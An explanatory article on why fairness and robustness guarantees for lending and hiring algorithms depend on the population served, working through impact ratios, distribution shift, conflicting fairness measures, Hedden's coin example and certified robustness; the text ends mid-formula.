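# Why fairness and robustness guarantees depend on the population a decision system serves

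## What it means to guarantee something about a decision system

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software to make or advise on decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Regulators and customers often want two kinds of guarantee about this software. A fairness guarantee concerns how the system treats groups of people, such as men and women. A robustness guarantee concerns how steady its decisions remain when information is missing, noisy or unlike what the designers expected.

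Most fairness and robustness guarantees are statements about averages over a particular group of people, so they may not hold for a different group. For example, a lender can prove that its system approves men and women at equal rates in one city, then use the same system in another city and find that the rates there are far apart. Much of the research on these guarantees examines which facts about people a guarantee depends on, how to establish those facts, and what happens when they change.

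### Rules, populations and averages

A decision rule is the fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision. Here x stands for the recorded facts, or features (income, existing debts, years in the current job), and f(x) stands for the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The rule may be a single line of code or a large neural network, because only its inputs and outputs matter here.

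A population is the people the rule is applied to, described by how often each combination of features, group and outcome occurs among them. For a lender, the outcome is whether an applicant would repay, which the lender cannot know in advance. Mathematically, a population is a probability distribution. The textbook chapter *Classification* likens it to a static table in which every row is a kind of person and has a weight. In an early example from 1693, Edmond Halley tabulated births and deaths in a small town to estimate life expectancy, and investors used such estimates to price annuities. The chapter also warns that real populations change, sometimes rapidly, while the table stays fixed.

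With a rule and a population in hand, the average decision for a group g is

average decision for g = Σₓ f(x) × P(x | g)

where P(x | g) is the share of group g that has features x. Take each combination of features, look up the decision that the rule gives it, weight the decision by how common the combination is in the group, and add everything up. For a yes-or-no rule the result is simply the group's approval rate. The first factor, f(x), comes from the code. The second comes entirely from the population, and no amount of reading the code will supply it.

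### One rule in two cities

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose income is above a fixed line and refuses everyone else. In city A, 60% of both male and female applicants are above the line. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average decision for each group is 1 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.60. In city B, 60% of male applicants but only 42% of female applicants are above the line, so the average decision is 0.60 for men and 0.42 for women.

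A common way to compare such figures is the impact ratio, which is a group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group. For women it is 0.60/0.60 = 1.0 in city A and 0.42/0.60 = 0.70 in city B. If 500 men and 500 women apply in city B, 300 men and 210 women get loans. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. It holds in city A but not in city B, even though both cities use the same rule and the rule does not include gender.

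The approval rates show that a certificate of equal treatment from city A is no evidence of equal treatment in city B. They are not enough to show whether the rule is unjust in city B, because the lender might defend the income cutoff as a good predictor of repayment, and approval rates alone cannot confirm or refute that.

Guarantees about fairness and robustness "hold with respect to the distribution of the world" in which the system operates, according to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI* (Choi, 2023). For example, one way to check whether automated loan decisions are biased against a gender is to compare the average decision for each gender, which requires knowing how applicants' features are distributed within each gender.

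The earlier *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making* (Choi, 2022) explains the mechanism through proxies, which are variables that correlate with a protected attribute, as zip code can with race. A proxy's strength depends on the population, so a variable that seems harmless in one place may be a problem in another. In the example, learning that an applicant is above the income line reveals nothing about gender in city A, but in city B, where equal numbers of men and women apply, 59% of the people above the line are men. Choi also concludes that a fairness guarantee computed from a description of the population is meaningful only if that description fits the real data.

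### The four-fifths rule of thumb

People usually judge whether 0.70 is low by the four-fifths rule from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, and other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), the agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially different rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

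EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the arithmetic. Each group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 80% indicates adverse impact. In the document's example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 85%, 80% and 75%, so only the rate for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact. The lender in city B also falls below the threshold, and would need to approve 48% of women to reach it.

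The same questions and answers describe the threshold as "not intended as a legal definition" and as a practical way of keeping enforcement agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. Smaller gaps can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. Larger gaps may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has made the pool of female or minority candidates unrepresentative of that group's normal pool. The second exception addresses the problem seen in the two cities, where the same procedure yields a different ratio because different people apply. Where local numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC text also lets agencies consider the effect a procedure had "in similar circumstances elsewhere". That is sensible only if the circumstances really are similar, since evidence from city A would have cleared the lender in city B.

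Machine-learning researchers adopted the ratio and named it "disparate impact", after the legal doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, because courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Only regulators use the rule, out of court and for employment, so applying it to loans takes it outside its original setting. Watkins and colleagues also note that the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A system that approves 96% of one group and 90% of another has an impact ratio of 0.94, well above 0.8, but it refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

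The guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that calls them unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The opinion acknowledged that they were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final action in November 2026 to rescind their interpretive parts, effective January 2027, though no final rule had appeared at the time of that report. Congress set out the steps of a disparate-impact claim in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which an agency cannot rescind. Researchers still use the four-fifths threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which appeared two months after the opinion,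 calls the four-fifths rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States and treats any ratio below 0.80 as a failure. That legal description is hard to reconcile with Watkins and colleagues, but the rule does no harm as a convention for reporting how far apart two rates are, so long as the population is reported too.

### The population as a precondition

In program verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that software does what it should, a claim about a program has a precondition, which states what inputs may arrive, and a postcondition, which states what must then be true of the result. For example, a routine that divides a by b is correct given the precondition that b is not zero. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to fairness. The precondition becomes a population model,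 a mathematical description of the population that replaces a data set, and the postcondition becomes the fairness property. The paper notes that a program for allocating mortgages might be fair for one set of applicants but unfair for another.

Written this way, the lender's guarantee is that if 60% of men and 60% of women are above the income line, then the rule that approves everyone above the line has an impact ratio above 0.8. City B doesn't meet the "if" condition, so the guarantee remains true there, but the lender can't use it to conclude anything about the rule's impact ratio in that city.

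Albarghouthi and colleagues give an example of a hiring program that reads two features, the ranking of an applicant's college (lower is better) and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college ranking exceeds −5. Ethnicity is not an input. The population model is a short program that generates imaginary applicants. College rankings follow a bell curve with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, experience follows one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, and members of the protected group have 5 added to their college ranking. The hiring rate is about 9.0% for the protected group and 18.6% for everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.48. Removing the line that adds 5 makes the ratio exactly 1 without any change to the hiring program, so the entire disparity comes from that line of the population model.

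Writing the population down also lets others dispute it. When a claim rests on a data set, as the paper points out, one can always ask whether the data represent the people the claim is about, and the claim itself does not settle this. The 2016 paper describes a scenario in which a government agency publishes a population model, built for instance from census data, and every organisation has to check its software against it.

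### Statements about every input

Some guarantees do not depend on the population. "The decision does not depend on gender" means that for any features x, changing the applicant's gender leaves the decision unchanged. "Higher income never hurts" means that if two applicants differ only in income, the one with the higher income does at least as well. Each is a claim about every possible input, so a single counterexample refutes it, however rare that case is in practice. Someone with access to the code can in principle check such a claim once, and the result holds wherever the system is used.

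Both claims hold for the income-line rule everywhere, yet its impact ratio is 1.0 in one city and 0.70 in the other. If a bank answers a complaint about unequal approval rates by saying that its software never reads gender, the statement is true but doesn't address the complaint. The answer is even weaker when the software uses richer inputs. *Classification* explains that many features, each only slightly correlated with gender, can together predict it accurately, as the websites in a person's browsing history do. A learning algorithm trained without the gender column can then use other columns in its place and learn essentially the same rule.

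Guarantees about averages have the opposite weakness. In city A, the lender could approve men by income and women by a lottery that gives each woman a 60% chance. Demographic parity would hold, but a woman with a high income could be refused while a woman with a low income was approved. *Classification* describes a more harmful version, in which a company hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people hired from the second group then perform worse, and the group acquires a bad record.

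The wording of a guarantee does not always show whether it covers every input or is a claim about probability. "Similar applicants get similar decisions" sounds like a claim about every pair of applicants, but Albarghouthi and colleagues require only that the chance of two similar applicants receiving different decisions be below some small number. That version depends on the population, because someone has to specify how often each pair of applicants occurs. Some preconditions only rule out inputs, such as their example that no applicant is both a woman and a priest. A claim about every input that meets such a condition depends on which applicants can occur, but not on their proportions.

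### How two populations can differ

The lender established the property on City A, the tested population, and applies the rule in City B, the deployment population. Any difference between the two populations is a distribution shift. Researchers classify shifts by which parts of the distribution changed, because a guarantee may depend on some parts and not others.

In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but the probability of each outcome given the features does not. Suppose that in both cities 90% of applicants above the income line would repay, and 60% of those below it. If fewer women are above the line in city B than in city A, but women with the same income are equally likely to repay in both cities, the difference between the two groups is a covariate shift. The base rate, the share of the group that would repay, is still lower in city B, at about 73% compared with 78% in city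 A, because the mix of incomes is different.

In prior shift, by contrast, the base rate changes but the distribution of features among people with a given outcome does not. This could happen if the lender opens an online form and attracts more applicants who have no intention of repaying. Both before and after the change, 68% of applicants who would repay state an income above the line, as do 28% of those who would not. If the share who would repay drops from 80% to 60%, the approval rate falls from 60% to 52%, and the share of approved loans that borrowers repay falls from 91% to 78%.

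Under conditional shift, people with the same features now have different outcomes. For example, after a town's largest employer closes, last year's tax returns still put 60% of men and 60% of women above the line, but only 70% of those above it now repay, down from 90%. The approval rates haven't changed and the impact ratio is still 1.0, so a check on approvals would not detect a problem. Fairness measures that use outcomes can change a great deal, particularly if the employer's staff were mostly men. Conditional shift overlaps somewhat with prior shift, which also lowered the repayment rate at a given income in the online example. Under prior shift, however, the distribution of features within each outcome stays the same.

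The simplest change in a population is a change in group sizes. Suppose men go from half of the applicants in city B to four-fifths. If men's and women's approval rates stay at 60% and 42%, their ratio stays at 0.70, but the overall approval rate rises from 51% to about 56%. The system would now meet a guarantee to approve at least 55% of applicants, which it failed to meet before, although nobody gets a better decision. Average accuracy can improve in the same way when the group for which the rule works badly becomes a smaller share of applicants.

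These shifts also differ in how soon a lender can notice them. Changes in incomes or group sizes show up in applications immediately. A lender sees a change in repayment at a given income only as loans fall due, and only among the people it approved.

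## Choosing a fairness measure and seeing which facts about the population it uses

A lender that promises to treat groups equally has to say which quantity will be equal. It could compare approval rates, error rates, or repayment rates among the people it approves. These quantities depend on different facts about the population, so a change in the population can make one of them unequal across groups while another stays equal.

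### Five measures

Several fairness measures use two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share approved among those who would not. "Positive" here means repayment. Tools that predict crime or default usually call the bad outcome positive, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

Demographic parity compares approval rates across groups. It depends on how features are distributed in each group and ignores outcomes, so a lender can check it from applications alone. But Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, because it ignores outcomes, even a rule that perfectly predicted who would repay would fail demographic parity wherever two groups repay at different rates.

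Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only the same true positive rate. Both depend on the features of repayers and non-repayers in each group, but not on how many repayers there are. Both are hard for a lender to measure because it would have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

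Predictive parity requires that the approved members of each group repay at the same rate. It depends on everything equalized odds depends on, and also on the base rate. It is easier to observe than equalized odds because it concerns only people who received loans.

Calibration within groups applies to risk scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Among applicants the lender scores at 0.8, 80% of the men and 80% of the women must repay, and likewise for every other score. The number of people who receive each score doesn't matter. *Classification* reports that ordinary machine learning often comes close to calibration even when calibration isn't required. A random forest, a standard learning method, was trained to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were roughly calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women.

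Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares pairs of people. Someone first specifies a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the loan. The rule may use a lottery, and p(x) is the chance that it approves an applicant with features x. The requirement, known as a Lipschitz condition, is that for every pair

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

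The income-line rule fails this under any sensible distance, because two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can get opposite decisions. The lender could comply by letting the chance of approval rise gradually with income.

Individual fairness covers every possible pair of applicants, so it does not depend on the population and holds wherever the lender uses the rule. Its consequences for groups do depend on the population. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and pair each woman with a man who resembles her as closely as possible. The two approval rates can then differ by no more than the average distance within the pairs. That limit is zero if the men and women have the same features, but it may allow a large gap if their features differ widely. Choosing how to measure distance also involves most of the moral judgement, since someone has to decide whether a man earning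 $40,000 and a woman earning $36,000 count as similar. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that this approach has basic conceptual problems and that group measures are at least as good at diagnosing bias.

### Approval rate and predictive value

The base rate connects the first three measures. Call it b. The people a rule approves in a group consist of repayers, who make up b × TPR of the group, and non-repayers, who make up (1 − b) × FPR. Therefore

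approval rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

predictive value = b × TPR / approval rate

where the predictive value is the share of approved people who repay.

Suppose a rule has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 for both men and women. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 70% of each group would repay, the rule approves 560 of the 700 repayers and 60 of the 300 non-repayers in each group. Both groups have an approval rate of 0.62 and a predictive value of 560/620, or about 0.90, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity all hold.

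Now suppose the women's base rate falls to 0.5, perhaps because a new advertisement attracts different applicants, while the features of women who would repay, and of those who would not, stay the same. The rule approves 400 of the 500 women who would repay and 100 of the 500 who would not. Women's approval rate drops to 0.50 and their predictive value to 0.80, while the figures for men stay at 0.62 and 0.90. Equalized odds still holds, because a woman who would repay has the same 80% chance of a loan as before. The other two measures fail. The lender looks too strict with women because it approves them less often than men, but too lenient because the women it approves repay less often.

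The impact ratio is now 0.50/0.62, or 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. If the women's base rate fell a little further, below about 0.49, the lender would miss the threshold too.

### Which measures survive a change in base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove general versions of these results in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume prior shift within each group and allow the base rate to change by a different amount in each.

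Under that assumption, a rule that satisfies equalized odds will always continue to satisfy it. The rule's decision depends only on a person's features and group. Women who would repay have the same mix of features as before, so the rule approves the same share of them. The same reasoning applies to women who would not repay, and to men. Any other measure that depends only on decisions among people with a given outcome, such as equality of opportunity, also continues to hold.

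For demographic parity, it helps to rewrite the approval rate as FPR + b × (TPR − FPR). The difference TPR − FPR measures how well the rule separates repayers from non-repayers, and it is zero for a rule that does no better than a lottery. If a group's base rate changes by δ, its approval rate changes by δ × (TPR − FPR). Demographic parity that held before the shift therefore holds afterwards exactly when

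δ_men × (TPR_men − FPR_men) = δ_women × (TPR_women − FPR_women)

Asiaee and Aryan's theorem gives two ways for parity to survive a change in base rates. Either the rule is uninformative in both groups, or the changes in the two groups' base rates stand in a fixed ratio that depends on how informative the rule is in each group. For a rule that satisfies equalized odds, the ratio is one, so both base rates must move by the same number of percentage points. The proof covers only rules that are uninformative in both groups or in neither, but the equation also applies to rules that are uninformative in just one, such as that of the lender that approved men by income and 60% of women by lottery. Women's approval rate stays at 60% whatever happens to their base rate, so parity survives as long as the men's base rate doesn't move.

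When both base rates change in the same proportion, demographic parity survives only if the two groups also have the same FPR. The paper also remarks informally that parity survives any such change, but this does not follow from the theorem. Suppose men have a base rate of 0.6, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, while women have a base rate of 0.4, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4. Both approval rates are 56%. If both base rates halve, the approval rates become 38% for men and 48% for women. To keep parity, the women's base rate must move one and a half times as many points as the men's. If the men's falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the women's from 0.4 to 0.1, both approval rates are 44%.

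Predictive parity is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of repayers for each non-repayer:

odds among approved people = odds in the whole group × TPR/FPR

Approval multiplies a group's odds of repayment by TPR/FPR, which is 4 for both groups in the worked example. Men's odds rise from 7 to 3 to 28 to 3 among approved men, and women's even odds rise to 4 to 1. Predictive parity that held before a shift therefore continues to hold only if the odds of repayment change by the same factor in both groups. The exception is a rule that never approves a non-repayer, whose predictive value is always 1. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on predictive parity lists equal values of TPR/FPR as a special case, but equal values alone don't guarantee predictive parity, which fails in the worked example.

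In a simulation of such shifts, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 while the gap in approval rates grew from about zero to more than 0.2. Because the simulated data satisfy the assumption by construction, the result confirms the algebra but can't show how often real populations shift in this way.

Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds an attractive choice where base rates are likely to change. That advice depends on the kind of shift, as the income-line rule shows. With repayment rates of 90% above the line and 60% below it, the rule in city A approves 69% of the women who would repay and 27% of those who would not, the same as for men. City B differs by covariate shift, with fewer women above the line, and there the figures for women are 52% and 15%. Equalized odds fails, while predictive parity survives, because 90% of the people approved in each group repay. (If repayment kept rising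 with income above the line, a change in the mix of approved incomes could break predictive parity as well.)

Calibration also still holds under covariate shift, provided each score is the true chance of repayment for people with those features, whatever their group. Demographic parity still holds under conditional shift, as it did in the town whose largest employer closed. A lender choosing a measure for its stability would need to know which shift to expect and have a reason to think the stable measure is the fair one.

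### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's developer replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that both sides could be right because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

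Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a rule can't in general satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when base rates differ. This follows from the odds formula. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the rule multiplies their odds of repayment by the same factor, so the odds among approved people can be equal only if the odds in the whole groups were equal. The exception is a rule that never approves a non-repayer, which can satisfy both measures even if it refuses many repayers. Accounts of the theorem usually give perfect prediction as the only exception.

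Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. They considered calibration within groups together with two conditions that resemble equalized odds: people who would repay have the same average score in each group, and so do people who would not. Call these averages s₁ and s₀. A group's average score is then b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀. Calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate, so

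b = b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀, which gives b/(1 − b) = s₀/(1 − s₁)

If both groups have the same s₁ and s₀, they must have the same base rate, unless s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means the scores predict everyone's outcome perfectly.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. When two groups share a TPR and an FPR, their approval rates differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which is zero only if the base rates are equal or the rule is uninformative. Demographic parity and predictive parity, however, can hold together. With base rates of 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women, a lender could approve half of each group and have 90% of approved borrowers in each group repay. It would then approve 64% of the men who would repay and 90% of the women who would. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie work out which sets of common measures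 a rule can satisfy together, to complement the impossibility results.

These theorems are therefore as much about populations as about rules. In the worked example, one rule satisfied all three measures while both groups had a base rate of 0.7. Once the women's base rate fell, no rule that made both kinds of mistake could satisfy all three. A lender that promises several kinds of fairness at once is also promising, perhaps without realising it, that base rates will stay equal.

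In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) reject the conclusion some scholars drew from the theorems, that fair prediction is impossible. They argue that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts among flawed criteria that don't match the usual social, economic or legal understandings of fairness, and so set no basic limit on fair machine learning. Whether they are right depends on whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

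### One cutoff, different error rates

A lender can apply the same standard to everyone and still make mistakes at different rates in different groups. In city B, men and women face the same income cutoff, and men and women with the same income are equally likely to repay. Yet the rule refuses 48% of the women who would repay and 31% of the men who would. This is because a larger share of women have incomes below the cutoff, where the rule refuses everyone even though most would repay.

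Corbett-Davies and Goel took this problem, called infra-marginality, from Ayres's earlier work on police practices and brought it into the debate about algorithms. A cutoff determines what happens to marginal applicants, those whose risk is close to it, but error rates average over everyone, including people far from the cutoff, so they depend on how risk is spread within a group. Two groups can have different error rates under the same cutoff only because one has more borderline cases.

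To equalise the error rates, the lender would have to treat people with the same income differently. It could bring women's TPR in city B up to the men's 69% by approving about 36% of the women below the line by lottery. Women's FPR would then rise from 15% to 46%, far above the men's 27%. Some of the extra loans would go to women who default, leaving them with debts and damaged credit records. In a talk abstract reproduced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

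The conflict appears in real credit data. *Classification* uses 2003 Federal Reserve statistics on 174,047 people and assumes that a default costs a lender six times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 86%. When the lender sets cutoffs to maximise profit, the TPR for Asian borrowers is twice that for Black borrowers. When it must approve every group at the same rate, the FPR for Black borrowers is more than three times that for Asian borrowers. The lender earns more with a single cutoff for everyone than with equalized odds, and more with equalized odds than with demographic parity.

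Unequal error rates can still be harmful, and they are a reason to look for better data even if they don't prove that the cutoff is unfair. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a gap in error rates into three parts: bias, from a type of model that fits one group badly; variance, from having too little training data; and noise, from outcomes that the recorded features can't predict. If one group's outcomes are noisier, even the best possible rule has unequal error rates. Making them equal without new information means making the rule worse than it could be for someone. Chen and colleagues propose collecting more useful information about the group with the noisier outcomes. In city B, that might mean recording rent payments, so that the lender could recognise women below the income line who are likely to repay.

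Calibration has the opposite weakness, because a lender can achieve it by ignoring useful data. Suppose the lender in city B gives every man a score of 0.78 and every woman 0.73, the base rates of the two groups. These scores are calibrated within groups. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.75, it accepts every man and refuses every woman, including women with high incomes who have a 90% chance of repaying.

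### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden argues that fairness requires almost none of these measures. He describes a prediction procedure that is obviously fair and checks which measures it violates. If a fair procedure can violate a measure, fairness doesn't require that measure.

In the example, each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. The procedure uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and no other procedure could be expected to predict better.

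Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of tails people predicted to get heads | 30% | 40% |
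| Share of heads people predicted to get tails | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The procedure satisfies only one of the eleven statistical measures that Hedden considers, calibration within groups. It violates the rest, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and harder to predict. The example goes further than the impossibility theorems, which leave open the possibility that all the measures would be compatible if base rates were equal.

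Hedden's conclusion concerns only predictions, which can be fair even when someone uses them unfairly. He allows that a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong, for example that an algorithm relies on a proxy for race. He also holds that calibration may be necessary for fairness but is probably not sufficient. Calibration can also require using group membership. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, calibrated scores would have to depend on the room.

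For judging a guarantee, the two rooms are two populations, like the two cities. A rule can fail a fairness test because of the mix of people as easily as because of a fault in the rule itself.

### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the example leaves out what makes algorithmic prediction troubling. A coin's label describes that coin, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin many times. A lender can't rerun an applicant's life, so it estimates the chance of repayment from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues compare a car insurer that bases a driver's premium on that driver's own record with one that uses the records of people of the same age and gender. They consider the second practice wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, because it doesn't treat the driver as an individual. It might be acceptable only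 if the harm from mistakes is shared proportionately between groups, which might require equalized odds.

This reply shows that a measure could be necessary for fairness when predictions are based on other people's data, as they are in nearly all machine learning. It doesn't establish that any particular measure is necessary, as Viganò and colleagues acknowledge. It is also stronger against Hedden's coin example than against a second version of the argument, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults for real people who are assigned to rooms at random. The measures can still fail between the rooms, yet nobody is treated worse because of their room, even if the algorithm learned from other people's records.

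The random rooms example has a weakness, because with thousands of people in each room, random assignment would make the rooms nearly identical and large gaps would almost never occur. Large gaps between real groups, such as Black and white borrowers, have causes, and several philosophers think those causes matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant adds that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble proving it. The women below the line in city B who would repay are in this position. Hedden can accept that this is unjust but attribute the injustice to the society that produced their incomes rather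 than to the model. That distinction may matter less to a lender deciding whether to pay for better data than it does to philosophers.

Other critics question calibration, the one measure that the coin example didn't rule out. Hu argues that a score can mean the same thing for men and women but different things for other groups those people belong to, unless its predictions are perfect. Eva proposes a weaker requirement, base rate tracking, under which differences in groups' average scores must match differences in their base rates. The coin example satisfies it, since the average score in each room is 0.5. But Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ, unless the scores predict perfectly. The earlier algebra shows why. If two groups have the same s₁ and s₀,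 their average scores differ by the difference in base rates times (s₁ − s₀), which is too small unless the scores predict perfectly.

Another response is that the right measure depends on what the decision does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayson and Grant both note that wrongly labelling more Black defendants as high-risk seems unfair if the label leads to prison, but not if it leads to helpful services. *Fair equality of chances* turns this into a general principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same prospects, regardless of group. If actual ability to repay justifies a loan, then people who would repay should have equal chances of getting one, which is equalized odds. If the lender's decision itself justifies unequal treatment, then people who receive the same decision should have the same chance of a good outcome,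 which is predictive parity. The principle doesn't settle which measure is right, but a lender who chooses one has to defend the corresponding view of what justifies unequal treatment.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to remove the conflict by matching people from the two groups who are alike in everything except group membership, then applying equalized odds and predictive parity to the matched people. If an auditor in city B matches men and women by whether they are above the income line, both matched groups have the same approval rate, error rates and predictive value, so the lender passes every test. But the matched sample is a new population, in which women no longer have lower incomes than men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such matching makes sense for race or sex, because differences in income or education, for example, may be part of what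 it is to belong to those groups. Even someone who accepts matching needs to know which features the auditor matched on, because in this example income accounts for the entire gap in approval rates.

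## Stating robustness and explanations for a given population

Robustness guarantees, like fairness guarantees, depend on both the decision rule and the population. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and errors in credit files can move a recorded score up or down by as much as 10 points. An applicant whose correct score is 650 will get a loan despite any such error, but one whose correct score is 605 might not. The cutoff determines which scores these errors put at risk, but the number of people with those scores depends on who applies.

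### Certificates and how many people have them

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with built-in guarantees, call a rule robust at an input x within radius r if every input that close to x gets the same decision:

if d(x, x′) ≤ r, then f(x) = f(x′)

where d measures the distance between two inputs. A certificate is a radius for which someone has proved this. For the credit rule, the largest possible certificate is the distance from the applicant's score to the cutoff, so an applicant with a score of 647 has a certificate of 47 points. With complicated rules, the radius that one can prove is often smaller than the true one, so the lack of a certificate doesn't show that a decision is fragile.

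The certificates for the tutorial's networks come from the Lipschitz condition, which also defines individual fairness. If changing the features by one unit can never move a score by more than L, and an applicant's score is m above the cutoff, then no feature change smaller than m/L can reverse the decision.

A score of 647 has the same certificate in every city, because the certificate depends only on the rule. Developers usually report a different figure, the share of a population whose inputs have a certificate at a chosen radius. At a radius of 10 points, applicants who score between 590 and 610 have no certificate. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 650 and standard deviation 50, about 9.7% of applicants fall in that range. If the mean is 610, with the same standard deviation, about 15.5% do. The lender could truthfully claim that its decisions withstand credit-file errors of this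 size for about 90% of the first population, but only about 84% of the second.

The two populations could also be men and women who apply to the same lender. Errors of the same size would then put more women's decisions at risk, because more women are close to the cutoff.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) point out in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* that if even a tiny part of the population lies close to the boundary between approval and refusal, a lender cannot promise that no applicant's decision could flip. The lender could remove the boundary by approving everyone, which would certify every decision against changes of any size, but it would then lend to everyone who is going to default.

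As that example suggests, a decision with a certificate is stable but may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues therefore use robust accuracy, the probability that a random member of the population gets a decision that is both correct and robust. Robust accuracy depends on outcomes as well as features. In the town whose largest employer closed, it would fall even if applicants' credit scores, and therefore the share of applicants with certificates, stayed the same.

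*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports both kinds of figure for a classifier that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, into 1,000 categories. A radius of 0.14 allows a change of about 36 brightness levels out of 255 in a single pixel, or smaller changes spread over many pixels. At that radius, 70.1% of the test images had a certificate, but only 56.1% had both a certificate and a correct label. For the other 14%, the certificate guaranteed that a wrong label would stay the same. At a radius of 0.5, the two shares were 54.7% and 47.6%. All four figures describe ImageNet photographs and would probably be lower for a collection with more ambiguous images.

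A faulty program can also issue false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that some earlier certification programs were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

### Robustness to random noise

A certificate covers the worst error within its radius. If errors are random, the lender may care more about how often they actually change a decision, and to work that out it needs a second distribution, which describes the noise. The quantity of interest is

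P( f(x) = f(x + n) )

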